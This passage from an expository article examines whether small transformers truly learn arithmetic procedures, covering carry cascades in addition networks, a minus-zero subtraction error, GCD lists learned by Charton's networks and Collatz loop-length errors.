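The theorem also assumes that the tester sees only the network's answers. Someone who could read the three-gate circuit would notice that one gate responds only to *a* = 5. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to parts of trained networks. It translates a small circuit into logic, and a solver either confirms a proposed description of the circuit or returns an input on which the description fails. In a model the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the method verified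 a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, over a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. This required removing the model's normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with short programs. A proof that an adder has no hidden override would have to cover every component that can affect the answer.

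## Can extra examples stand in for an extra layer?

Most retraining experiments change the training data but not the network's design, so they can't show whether another layer would have helped more. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) traced how a one-layer transformer adds and found that it was unreliable when a carry had to cross two or more columns in a row, which they call a cascade. They named two possible remedies, targeted training data and a change of architecture, and tried both in a follow-up paper with Clement Neo (revised July 2026).

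### What the one-layer network computes

The network had three attention heads and added two five-digit numbers, writing the leading digit of the answer first. It trained on fewer than two million of the ten billion possible problems, so it couldn't have memorised most answers. Quirke and Barez tested what each part did by ablating it (replacing its output with an average value) and measuring how much worse the network became.

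They found that the network works out each digit in a single step, just before writing it. For the thousands digit, each of the three heads looks at a different column:

- One head adds the two thousands digits and drops any carry, so 7 + 8 gives 5.
- Another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry, sums to nine or does neither.
- The last checks whether the tens column produces a carry.

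The feed-forward step then adds 1 to the thousands digit if the hundreds produce a carry, or if the hundreds sum to nine and the tens produce a carry. On problems without carries, ablating the adding head raised the loss (the error measure that training reduces) from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feed-forward step has memorised an answer for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, but they did not prove this experimentally.

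No head brings in information from more than two columns to the right. If the hundreds and the tens both sum to nine, the thousands digit depends on the units, which the network cannot take into account. It can therefore solve 45 + 55 but cannot reliably solve 445 + 555. Its two-column lookahead is still one column longer than the lookahead Baeumel and colleagues propose for language models.

A second one-layer network, with a different seed and training algorithm, had the same strengths and weakness. Two networks are a small sample, but their agreement is better explained by a missing step than by scattered errors.

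### Which wrong answer to expect

The follow-up paper illustrates this failure with 0901 as the answer to 555 + 446, but the algorithm that Quirke and Barez published earlier gives 0001. In that algorithm, the carry from the units can cross the tens and change the hundreds digit from 9 to 0, but it can't go on to produce the leading 1. A network that can't carry across even one column that sums to nine would answer 0901.

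The two limits also lead to very different error rates on random problems. A carry fails to cross two columns when it starts in one of the three rightmost columns and the digits in each of the next two columns sum to nine. The probability of this is 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.0135.

| How far a carry can travel | Answer to 555 + 446 | Expected errors per million random five-digit additions |
|---|---|---|
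| Into the next column only | 0901 | about 174,000 |
| Across one column that sums to nine | 0001 | 13,500 |
| Any distance | 1001 | 0 |

An earlier version of the follow-up lists 12,621 errors per million for a one-layer, five-digit network. If the researchers drew those test problems at random, the count is close to what the published algorithm predicts and far too low for a network that answers 0901. However, the count can't show that every error was a cascade. Quirke and Barez also say that the network computes the first two answer digits slightly differently, in a way they did not fully work out.

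A shortage of examples probably did not cause the shortest failures. At the same rate, 1.5 million random training problems would contain about 20,000 carries that cross two columns, and Quirke and Barez added more to their training data. But the enrichment may have been mild. They report that 6 per cent of the training cases needed a carry to cross a column that sums to nine. If each case is a single answer digit, which would fit the other shares they report, the figure for random problems would be about 3 per cent.

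In their explanation, Quirke and Barez assume that such a small network can't do both ordinary carries and cascades accurately, so training favours ordinary carries, which are more common. If so, adding enough cascades to the training data might make the network better at them and worse at ordinary carries.

### More examples, more heads or another layer

In an appendix to the follow-up, Quirke, Neo and Barez list the changes they made while trying to lower the loss of their addition network.

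| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| More cascades in the training data | Faster training, but no lower loss |
| Four or five heads in the single layer instead of three | No lower loss |
| The word "equals" in place of the equals sign, to allow more steps before the answer | No lower loss |
| Two layers with two heads each | No significant reduction |
| Two layers with three heads each | Much lower loss |

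The first row is the closest to a direct test of undersampling. It doesn't include the number of layers, but the next row has a single layer and the list ends with the move to two, so the data comparison almost certainly used a one-layer network.

After 20,000 rounds of training on five-digit addition, the one-layer network had a loss of about 0.008 and the two-layer network had a loss of 0.0000027, about 3,000 times lower. In the same paper, a one-layer network made 12,621 errors per million after 30,000 rounds, while a two-layer network with the same seed made none after 15,000 rounds.

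The failure of the longer equals sign helps explain why depth matters. In a one-layer transformer, attention has access only to the original tokens and their positions. A result computed at one position can't reach another unless the network outputs it as part of the answer. The five extra letters in the longer equals sign therefore add five positions where the network can compute, but it can't use the results. With a second layer, attention can gather what the first layer computed at other positions.

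In principle, a fourth head could have helped by reading one more column. But when Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer network with four heads, two of them attended to the same digits at the same time. Those two heads seem to have shared one task instead of reading another column.

One layer may be enough for short numbers. A single head could give each column ten times as much weight as the column to its right, and the feed-forward step could then test whether the weighted total is large enough to produce a carry. For five digits, the network would have to distinguish 99,999 from 100,000, which 32-bit arithmetic can do, but ten digits would require far more precision than 32 bits provide. The experiments therefore show only that training did not find a complete one-layer method, not that none exists.

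Another weakness of the comparison is that it measures success by the loss on training problems, and adding cascades makes those problems harder. Suppose that cascades cause all of the loss and that their share of the training problems rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If the average loss stays the same, the loss per cascade has fallen by 90 per cent, a large improvement that the reported figure would not show. Scoring both networks on the same fixed set of cascades would avoid this problem.

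The list also gives no amounts, so a much larger share of cascades might have worked. A second layer adds another set of heads and another feed-forward step as well as depth. Two layers with two heads each were not enough, so the number of heads also matters. But a one-layer network with five heads did no better than a one-layer network with three, even though it has nearly as many heads as a two-layer network with three in each layer.

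### How column labels combine

Quirke and colleagues describe an exact way to resolve every carry before writing the leading digit. Their method labels each column 1 if it creates a carry, 0 if it stops one, and U if its digits sum to nine.

Two neighbouring labels combine into one label for the pair. The result is the left label, or the right label if the left one is U.

For 555 + 448, the calculation runs as follows:

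1. The hundreds sum to 9, the tens to 9 and the units to 13, so the labels are U, U and 1.
2. The tens and units combine to give 1, so a carry enters the hundreds.
3. The hundreds label is U, so combining it with that 1 gives 1 again. The three columns together produce a carry, and the leading digit is 1.
4. The hundreds digit is 9 plus the incoming carry, which leaves 0.
5. The tens digit is also 9 plus a carry, which leaves 0, and the units leave 3. The answer is 1003.

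If the second number were 444, the units would also sum to nine. Nothing can carry into the units, so a U there counts as 0, and the same steps would give 0999.

The rule gives the same result however the labels are grouped, as long as they stay in order. A network can therefore combine the columns on the left before it has the units, or combine several groups at once. An early version of the paper used a slightly different rule that lacked this property because it kept the label for nine when the column to the right produced no carry. For 545 + 445, whose columns sum to 9, 8 and 10, combining from the left would produce a false leading 1, although combining from the right gives the correct 990.

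With only two layers, a network can't apply the rule one column at a time across ten columns, so it has to handle many labels together. The first layer could label the columns, and a head in the second could then attend to the nearest column to the right that isn't labelled U. This is the same problem as finding the latest write in the flip-flop task, and Liu and colleagues proved that two layers can solve that task.

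### Finding the cascade step inside the network

A low error rate alone doesn't show that a network follows this method. Quirke and colleagues first looked at the input positions where the network does useful computation. Their one-layer network did none until it reached the equals sign. A two-layer, five-digit network started earlier, at the hundreds digit of the second number, when it could first compare both hundreds digits. It then processed the tens and units digits as it read them.

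Ablation linked one of these early computations to cascades. When the researchers disabled a head at the units digit of the second number, accuracy fell on the first four digits of the six-digit answer but not on the last two. We would expect this if the head contributes to a combined label for the tens and units, which matters only for the hundreds digit and those to its left.

They also plotted the outputs of individual heads using principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the outputs vary most. For several heads, the outputs formed three groups that matched the three labels. Other heads had only two groups, which would be enough to show whether there is a carry but not to mark a column as uncertain.

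The strongest tests used activation patching, in which researchers copy a component's output from one problem into the network while it solves another. If a head passes on the label for the hundreds, copying its output should change only the carry from the hundreds. The results matched the proposed role of every head the researchers tested.

To solve a cascade, the model must combine the labels from separate columns, and those early tests did not show how it does this. The paper proposed that a first-layer head at the equals sign combined labels from four columns, but patching showed only that the head responded to the carry in its own column. A first-layer head can't read labels that the first layer has computed at other positions, so the model must combine them later.

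The July 2026 version addresses this gap with path patching, which changes only the signal that travels between two chosen components. Quirke and colleagues report that these tests, with controls, confirm a cascade step that works out carries across several columns, and that they rule out several other mechanisms. This is good evidence that the accurate networks contain the step and that it is not just a convenient description of their answers.

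The same version covers 46 networks that differ in seed, depth, number length and operation. The researchers trained them on a mix that was 60 per cent enriched, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors per million. The accurate networks share the same basic circuit, although according to the early version, small changes in training often moved a calculation to different heads. The researchers did the deeper patching only on representative networks, so the evidence for the cascade step is less direct in the others. The analysis also takes a great deal of human work, according to the early version.

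Seventeen of the 46 networks trained with this recipe missed the standard of ten errors per million. Subtraction was harder in the researchers' earlier results. A two-layer network for ten-digit subtraction made 6,672 errors per million after 75,000 training rounds. A three-layer network that learned both operations made 295 subtraction errors per million after the same number of rounds. Another three-layer network, which started with the weights of a trained adder, made only seven after 50,000 rounds. These are single networks with different seeds and numbers of heads, but they suggest that starting weights can matter as well as depth and data.

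### Two layers without enrichment

A full comparison would train one-layer and two-layer networks on both ordinary and enriched data, but the follow-up paper doesn't provide a clean result for two layers with ordinary data. Its account suggests that depth alone was not enough. The researchers trained networks with two or three layers, found long cascades on which the networks failed, and then added such cascades to the training data. Without a matched control, it isn't clear how much of the later accuracy came from the added examples.

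The closest evidence comes from Kruthoff, who trained networks on a random 30 per cent of all three-digit additions with totals below 1,000. All six two-layer networks reached perfect accuracy, but the one-layer networks did not. Two-layer networks also reached perfect accuracy when trained on only 10 per cent of the additions.

In these additions, a carry can cross only the tens column. This happens in about 4 per cent of them, so the smaller training set contained about 2,000 examples of it and the larger one about 6,000. Two-layer networks could therefore learn from a third as many of these examples as the failed one-layer networks had.

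Evidence from inside the networks also suggests that the one-layer networks lack a step. Kruthoff plotted the networks' internal states and found that the two-layer networks grouped problems by whether a digit needed a carried 1, but the one-layer networks never did. Disabling the two-layer networks' final feed-forward step usually made answers wrong by exactly one wherever a carry was due. On problems where the carry crossed the tens, accuracy on the hundreds digit fell to 12 per cent, and adding 1 to the network's output corrected the other 88 per cent.

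Kruthoff's one-layer networks seem to have been more limited than the one Quirke and Barez studied, which could carry across a single column. Kruthoff's networks had two heads instead of three and produced all the answer digits at once. Exactly what a one-layer network can compute evidently depends on more than its depth.

Kruthoff also trained a two-layer network on four-digit additions, and it reached perfect accuracy. In these additions a carry can cross two columns, the point at which Quirke and Barez's one-layer network began to fail. A second layer can therefore be enough for short cascades without enrichment. But a random 30 per cent of these additions contains about 60,000 such cascades, so they were not rare in absolute terms.

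Longer numbers are a much harder test of whether two layers need enriched data. A network trained on 40,000 batches of 64 random ten-digit problems sees about 2.6 million problems. About 58 of their carries would cross at least five columns, about five would cross at least six, and probably none would cross seven. If a two-layer network trained on these problems could still carry across nine columns, it would have learned a general rule from short examples. If it could not, but the same design trained on enriched data could, undersampling of long carries would be a good explanation for the difference.

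### One layer is enough when the units come first

Another way to avoid a second layer is to write the units digit first, so the network handles only one column and one carry at a time. Zarechnev's one-layer MicroAdder shows that training can find this kind of method.

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) give much broader evidence in *Position Coupling*. They trained one-layer networks with four heads on numbers of up to 30 digits, and the median network got more than 95 per cent of 200-digit additions entirely right. They chose the length and digits of each number uniformly at random, without adding extra carries.

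The networks also had substantial help with lining up the digits. Digits in the same column share a position code. Padding 653 + 49 = 702 with zeros and reversing the answer gives 653 + 049 = 2070, where the units digits 3 and 9 have the same code as the 2 that begins the answer. During training, the codes start from a random number, so that the network learns to use codes it will need only for longer additions.

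Cho and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with two heads and suitable position codes can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the network's internal representation. The attention patterns in their trained networks closely resembled those in the proof. They also prove that a one-layer transformer with no information about position can't add correctly, because it can't distinguish numbers that have the same digits in a different order.

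Keeping the digits in ordinary order made the one-layer networks slightly less accurate even at lengths they had trained on. This slight drop is consistent with failures on cascading carries, because a network that could carry across one column but not two would get only about 12 per cent of random 30-digit additions wrong. Larger networks, with six layers and eight heads, did better than the small ones when the researchers removed both the zero-padding and the digit reversal.

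Adding layers did not always help. With padded numbers and reversed answers, networks with one to five layers did about equally well on long additions, while those with six did slightly worse. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper networks learned shortcuts that worked only at the training lengths. An extra layer makes a more complex method possible, but training may still not find a general one.

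The 200-digit tests used random numbers, so they provide little evidence about very long carries. Only about one random 200-digit addition in 1,100 has a carry that crosses five columns. Writing the units first should make long carries easier, but only a structured test could confirm that these networks handle them.

### When a number minus itself gives minus zero

The follow-up also describes a subtraction error that looks more like a result of undersampling. The answers begin with a plus or minus sign, and some networks gave minus zero instead of plus zero when the two numbers were identical. Such problems made up 0.0001 per cent of the data, which is how often two random six-digit numbers match. Quirke and colleagues raised the share of these problems to 0.6 per cent.

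The error is easy to make because writing a minus sign whenever the first number isn't larger gives the right sign on every problem except those with identical numbers. To find the sign, a network can compare the numbers from the left until two digits differ. The answer is positive if the first number has the larger digit there and negative if it has the smaller one, but neither condition applies when every digit matches. Quirke and colleagues also suggest that their networks subtract a larger number from a smaller one by reversing the subtraction and changing the sign, which would turn 0 into minus zero.

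This mistake adds very little to the loss on random training data. In 40,000 batches of 64 subtractions, a six-digit network would see about three pairs of identical numbers, compared with about 15,000 after the enrichment. There are a million such pairs, so even the enriched data would cover less than 2 per cent of them. If a network of the same depth trained on the enriched data got the sign right on pairs it had not seen, undersampling would be the most likely explanation for the original error.

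The usual error count is a poor way to check this repair. Several six-digit networks that learned both addition and subtraction made between zero and five subtraction errors per million. But a million random subtractions contain only one identical pair on average, and have a 37 per cent chance of containing none. The researcher would need to test thousands of identical pairs separately, along with numbers that differ only in the units, to make sure the network hasn't started writing a plus sign whenever two numbers look nearly the same.

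## Does a higher score after retraining mean the algorithm was learned?

When extra examples raise a network's score, the network may have learned the general procedure, or it may have extended a rule that is still wrong. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in addition, where a good shortcut gives the same answer as the real method on almost every problem. They are easier to tell apart for the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two numbers exactly. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find GCDs and could predict nearly all their answers, including the wrong ones.

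### Euclid's algorithm and what the networks did instead

The standard method is Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder. Any number that divides both of the original numbers also divides the remainder, so the remainder can replace the larger number without changing the GCD. *The Quantum Euclid Algorithm and its Application to Factoring* (2026) uses 182 and 15 as an example:

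1. 182 = 12 × 15 + 2, so the GCD of 182 and 15 is the GCD of 15 and 2.
2. 15 = 7 × 2 + 1, so it is also the GCD of 2 and 1.
3. 2 = 2 × 1 + 0, so the GCD is 1.

For 735 and 330, the remainders are 75, 30, 15 and 0, so the GCD is 15. The method works for any two numbers in any base and needs no list of primes. The number of divisions varies by problem and can reach 28 for numbers up to a million.

Charton's networks had four layers and trained on pairs of numbers drawn evenly from 1 to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. Three rules describe their answers:

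1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. This held for about 99.9 per cent of pairs.
2. The GCDs that the network gets right are products of the primes that divide the base. In base 10, those primes are 2 and 5.
3. For any other GCD, the network answers with the largest number it gets right that divides the true GCD.

In base 10, the GCDs up to 100 that the network got right were 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The network behaves as if it holds this list and picks the largest entry that divides both numbers. For 735 and 330, that entry is 5. The correct GCD is 15, which is not on the list because the network has not learned to test for 3.

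The list depends on the base, as the answers for a few GCDs show.

| True GCD | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 | Answer in base 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

Divisibility tests that use a number's final digits explain most of this. A decimal number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, but whether it is divisible by 3 depends on all of its digits. In base 30, the last digit is enough to test for both. Charton adds that the networks learn only the tests that need no more than the last two digits. That claim fits the results for the larger bases but not for base 10, where testing for 8 takes three digits and testing for 16 takes four.

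Errors this regular are strong evidence that the networks do not use Euclid's algorithm. A network that ran the algorithm but could do only a few divisions would fail on pairs that need many. The three rules predict failures on different pairs. The numbers 300,015 and 300,030 need only two divisions, yet the rules predict that the base-10 network will answer 5 instead of 15. The numbers 832,040 and 514,229 need 28 divisions, the most possible in this range, but the rules predict that the network will correctly answer 1, because 1 is the only number on its list that divides both.

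The symbolic integrator's division errors were much less informative, because no known rule predicts which coefficients it gets wrong. Even the rules for GCDs describe only the networks' answers, since Charton compared inputs with outputs without examining the networks' components. Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, found the step for long carries inside their accurate adders.

### How 13 right answers make 84.7 per cent

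On random pairs, the base-10 network scored 84.7 per cent. Charton also built a test set with about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. On that set, the network got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right.

Both scores follow from the list. The chance that two random numbers have GCD *k* is very nearly

6/(π²*k*²),

which is 60.8 per cent for a GCD of 1, 15.2 per cent for 2 and only 0.3 per cent for 15. Adding up 1/*k*² for the 13 known values gives

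1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/25 + 1/64 + … + 1/10,000 ≈ 1.387,

and multiplying by 6/π², or about 0.608, gives 84.3 per cent. The reported score is slightly higher, probably because it is the best of six experiments. The ready-made GCD example in *Int2Int* (2025), a software package for experiments of this kind, scores 84.6 per cent, again with 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 among the correct answers.

Charton calculates a higher ceiling of 88.6 per cent for a base-10 network that has learned every product of 2s and 5s, and suggests that networks fall short of such ceilings when they have not learned some of the higher powers. But the formula combines the two primes incorrectly. Summing the probabilities directly gives 84.4 per cent, so learning further powers of 2 and 5 could hardly have raised the network's score. The gap is wider in base 15, where the formula gives 80.3 per cent, the direct sum gives 71.2, and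 the network scored 71.7.

A network that always answers 1 would get the GCD right for 61 per cent of random pairs, and in some prime bases the networks rarely answered anything else. The network using the best base, 420, reached 96.8 per cent accuracy with 38 correct GCDs, since 420 is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7.

The balanced test is also incomplete, because it contains no pairs with a GCD above 100. These make up about 0.6 per cent of random pairs.

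### Better data and a longer list

Charton then changed the training data in several ways. The table gives the number of GCDs up to 100 that the networks got right.

| Training data | Base 10 | Best base |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers drawn evenly | 13 | 38 (base 420) |
| Large GCDs made more common | 14 | 62 (base 10,000) |
| Small numbers made more common | 48 | 73 (base 2401) |
| Both made more common | 65 | 91 (several bases) |
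| Numbers drawn evenly, every GCD equally common | 10 to 17 | 99 (several bases) |

In the second row, the chance of a GCD of *k* is proportional to 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*², a distribution that Charton calls log-uniform. This added only one entry, 32, for the base-10 network, though it should have helped a great deal if the network had failed only because large GCDs were rare. A milder change in base 30 spread 5 per cent of the training pairs evenly over the GCDs. The network still learned only 27 GCDs, but it did so in 175 epochs (rounds of 300,000 examples) instead of 660.

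Making small numbers more common worked much better. When Charton drew the two numbers themselves from a log-uniform distribution, one-digit numbers became as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 100 in 11 per cent of the training pairs, compared with about three in 300 million pairs when numbers are drawn evenly. Charton suggests that the networks memorise these easy problems and that this helps them with harder ones.

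The base-10 network's score on random pairs rose from 84.7 to 97.6 per cent, but the three rules still described its answers, except that the list now included some small primes that do not divide 10, such as 3, 7 and 11, and many of their products. The higher score therefore did not show that the network had learned to compute GCDs.

In base 2401, the network scored 99.1 per cent on random pairs and got 73 GCDs right. The 27 it missed were the 16 primes from 29 to 97, eight of their multiples, and 49, 81 and 98. It answered 7 when the GCD was 49 and 1 when it was 29. Anyone who knows this list can write down as many failing inputs as they like, such as 290,029 and 290,058, whose GCD is 29.

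When the training answers were log-uniformly distributed as well, the best networks got every GCD up to 100 right except the nine primes from 59 to 97. Euclid's algorithm treats 53 and 59 the same way, so a network that had learned it should get both right. The training data contained no GCD above 100, so the test covered only answers that appeared in training. When Charton extended the training GCDs to 200, the number of correct GCDs up to 100 fell in 14 of 17 bases. We would expect this if the networks learned GCDs piece by piece and had fewer training examples for each piece.

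The two test scores could also move in opposite directions. Training on log-uniformly distributed answers raised the base-10 network from 48 to 65 correct GCDs but lowered its score on random pairs from 97.6 to 94.3 per cent. The change cut the share of training pairs with a GCD of 1 from 61 to 19 per cent. In base 2, the network no longer learned to answer 1, and its score on random pairs dropped from 94.4 to 16.5 per cent.

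Larger networks did not solve the problem. In base 30, with evenly drawn numbers, a one-layer network with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3 per cent on random pairs, and a 24-layer network with 714 million parameters scored 93.4. Two older kinds of network, including the LSTM, learned similar lists.

A score can even rise without any change in the kinds of problem in the training data. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained base-1000 networks on about a billion examples of evenly drawn pairs. Networks that saw each pair once got 27 GCDs right on average, while networks that saw 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62 right. In another experiment, 50,000 randomly chosen pairs made up a quarter of the training, each appearing about 3,000 times, and the average rose to 69. Choosing pairs with larger GCDs for the repeated set worked no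 better than choosing them at random.

In the retraining tests on carries, a researcher who enriches the training data often repeats a small set of hard problems, and the repetition might account for some of the gain in score. The control data should therefore repeat ordinary problems equally often.

### A prime learned after a hundred flat epochs

The networks learned new GCDs in sudden jumps. One base-1000 network had learned 13 GCDs by epoch 84, all of them products of 2s and 5s. Its training loss then stayed flat for a hundred epochs. At epoch 188 it got 0.2 per cent of the pairs with a GCD of 3 right, and five epochs later, 93 per cent. It then learned multiples of 3, and by epoch 220 it had 22 correct GCDs.

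Charton compares this to "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. Charton's networks trained on new examples throughout, so they had no fixed set to memorise, but they showed the same sudden change after a long plateau.

A shortage of examples doesn't explain the delay. About 6.8 per cent of random pairs have a GCD of 3, so the network had trained on nearly four million such pairs by epoch 188. A researcher who stopped at epoch 150 could easily have concluded that the network couldn't learn to test for 3.

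The score can also jump without the network having learned a general method. In base 2023, learning the GCDs 2, 3 and 4 helped raise the score on random pairs from 63 to 91 per cent, but the network still got only 16 of the first 100 GCDs right. Charton describes the process as a sieve unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. When the network learns to test for a new prime, it splits its existing groups of pairs into those whose numbers are both divisible by that prime and the rest. For instance, a base-2 network that learns to test for 3 can separate pairs with GCDs of 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 from pairs whose GCD is a power of two.

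### When every answer is equally common

The simple description no longer held when all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common in training. A base-10 network got 81 per cent of random pairs right at epoch 266, 6 per cent at epoch 267 and 4 per cent at epoch 268, although the number of GCDs it predicted correctly stayed at about 14.

The network still grouped together pairs with GCDs such as 1, 3, 7, 9 and 11, because none of these is divisible by 2 or 5. With ordinary training data, 1 is by far the most common GCD in this group, so the network predicts 1. When all GCDs are equally common, the training data favors none of them, so its prediction changed from epoch to epoch. It predicted 1 at epoch 266, mostly 19 or 11 at epoch 267, and 73 at epoch 268. Whenever it predicted 1, its score on random pairs rose by 61 percentage points.

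With larger bases, this training eventually gave the highest counts of all, up to 99 correct GCDs. A base-1000 network reached 95, but it was right on only 43 per cent of pairs with a GCD of 1, 74 per cent with a GCD of 2 and 85 per cent with a GCD of 3. Even if it made no other mistakes, it would get only about 60 per cent of random pairs right, slightly fewer than a network that always answers 1 would.

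By then, the base-1000 network was giving many different answers to pairs with the same GCD, so the three rules no longer applied. The evidence for a list is therefore weaker in these high-scoring networks. They learned the largest GCDs first, which fits a network sorting out the smallest groups but doesn't establish how they do it.

### The Collatz sequence and loops that stop early

Euclid's algorithm is a loop whose length depends on the input. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied another calculation with this feature, based on the Collatz sequence. The rule for the sequence halves an even number and turns an odd number *n* into (3*n* + 1)/2. A "long step" starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. If the first loop runs *k* times and the second *j* times, the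 result is

((3/2)^*k* (*n* + 1) − 1) / 2^*j*.

Starting from 13, the first loop runs once and gives 20. The second runs twice, giving 10 and then 5, so the answer is 5.

The researchers trained a network in each base from 2 to 57 on odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 25 per cent in base 3 to 99.7 per cent in bases 16, 24 and 32. Accuracy rose in jumps to levels that were the same across bases, because the networks learned pairs of loop lengths in nearly the same order. A random odd number has loop lengths *k* and *j* with probability 1/2^(*k*+*j*). The base-3 network had learned only the case where both loops run once (*k* = *j* = 1), which covers 25 per cent of inputs. The base-11 network had also learned *k* = 2 with *j* = 1, which adds 12.5 per cent and explains its score of 37 per cent.

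The errors were about as regular as those on GCDs. In most odd bases, about 70 per cent of the wrong answers were two, four or eight times the right one, because the network had stopped halving too soon. Given this pattern, the base-11 network should answer 10 when given 13. Most of the other errors in these bases came from running the first loop too few times. The networks for bases 15 and 17 were both right or both wrong on 98 per cent of the same 100,000 problems, which gives an error consistency of about 0.93 on the scale that Geirhos and colleagues proposed.

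Charton and Narayanan conclude that the hard part is working out how long the loops should run, not doing the arithmetic. Their evidence is good for the weaker networks, but the best networks made a different kind of mistake. In base 24, 84 per cent of the wrong answers were within 1 per cent of the right one, typically with only some of the middle digits wrong. Stopping the second loop one round early would double the answer, and stopping the first one round early would cut it by about a third, so these networks seem to have had the right loop lengths and miscalculated the result. Their errors still depended on the input in a simple way. The base-24 network got no problem right when the first loop had to run 11 times or more, which happens whenever the starting number ends in at least eleven 1s in binary.

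In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks to output only the two loop lengths, which removes the arithmetic. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the lengths are visible in the final digits, the networks were perfect. In odd bases, they always answered that both loops run once and never exceeded 25 per cent accuracy, although many networks in the same bases did far better on the full calculation. A network's failure to output a quantity is therefore poor evidence that it can't use it.

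Undersampling explains transformers' errors on a single Collatz step well. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and turn odd ones into 3*n* + 1. With enough different training numbers, they reached full accuracy in all six bases tested, though reaching 90 per cent took about 410 numbers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8. In base 6, the carry out of a digit never depends on the carry coming in. In base 8, the digits 2 and 5 can pass a carry along, and transformers trained on too few numbers made more errors as runs of these digits got longer.

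### Practising the long loops

Long loops are rare in random data, so Charton and Narayanan also tested whether training on more of them would help. They made every length of the first loop from 1 to 16 equally common in training and left the test unchanged. Accuracy collapsed in the odd bases, falling from 82.8 to 0.1 per cent in base 9. A milder change to the training data reached only 0.3 per cent. Most even bases did slightly worse or about the same. Charton and Narayanan suggest that the odd-base networks need a large majority of easy cases to start learning at all.

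They conclude that changing the data at best brings no improvement, but base 24 may be an exception. Its accuracy rose from 99.7 per cent to a rounded 100 per cent, as expected if its last errors came from too few long loops in the training data. The enriched network trained on 600 million examples, about twice as many as in the main experiment, so longer training may also have contributed.

Even the perfect score doesn't show that the base-24 network learned the general procedure. Its enriched training data contained no first loop longer than 16, and a random test of 100,000 problems would contain only one or two problems with longer ones. Testing it on first loops of length 17 to 30 would show whether it had learned more than the lengths it was trained on.

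### Is a long enough list a cure?

Charton's conclusion about GCDs changed between versions of the study. In the first, *Can transformers learn the greatest common divisor?* (2023), Charton wrote that even the best networks trained on evenly drawn numbers had not learned to compute GCDs in general. In the later version, Charton concluded that transformers can learn the GCD, given enough examples and suitable training data.

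The case for the more generous view is that a complete list of prime powers always gives the right GCD within a fixed range. The prime powers that divide both numbers determine their GCD, so a network that could test for all 35 prime powers up to 100 would be right whenever the GCD was at most 100. To be right for every pair of numbers up to a million, it would need to test for 78,734 prime powers. No test within that range could then distinguish its answers from those of Euclid's algorithm. In discussing their Collatz networks, which also learned no general method, Charton and Narayanan note that many ordinary programs are limited too, because they handle only 32-bit or 64-bit integers.

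A 64-bit program for Euclid's algorithm is right on every pair of numbers that fits in 64 bits, but the GCD networks fail on numbers well inside their range whenever the answer has a prime factor they have not learned. The networks also learn new primes more and more slowly. With log-uniform numbers, the base-10 network learned 3 by epoch 25, 7 by epoch 220 and 11 by epoch 750.

For someone who needs GCDs only within a fixed range, a complete list would still solve the problem. The list can be checked by testing each prime power separately. A missing large one would barely change the score on a random test, because the largest prime powers are the GCD of very few pairs in the range. A prime above 500,000, for example, is the GCD only when both numbers equal that prime. Testing a hundred pairs for each of the 78,734 prime powers, or every pair where there are fewer than a hundred, takes about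 1.3 million problems, which is practical. This check works only if the network treats all pairs with the same GCD alike. Most of Charton's networks did, but those trained on data in which every GCD was equally common did not.

To find out whether a network had learned Euclid's algorithm, a researcher could remove from the training data every pair whose GCD is a multiple of 7, then test the network on those pairs. A base-10 network would still learn to write the digit 7, which appears in answers such as 17 and 37. If it had learned the algorithm, it should answer 7 when the GCD is 7, but if it had learned a list, it should answer 1 when the GCD is 7 and 2 when the GCD is 14.
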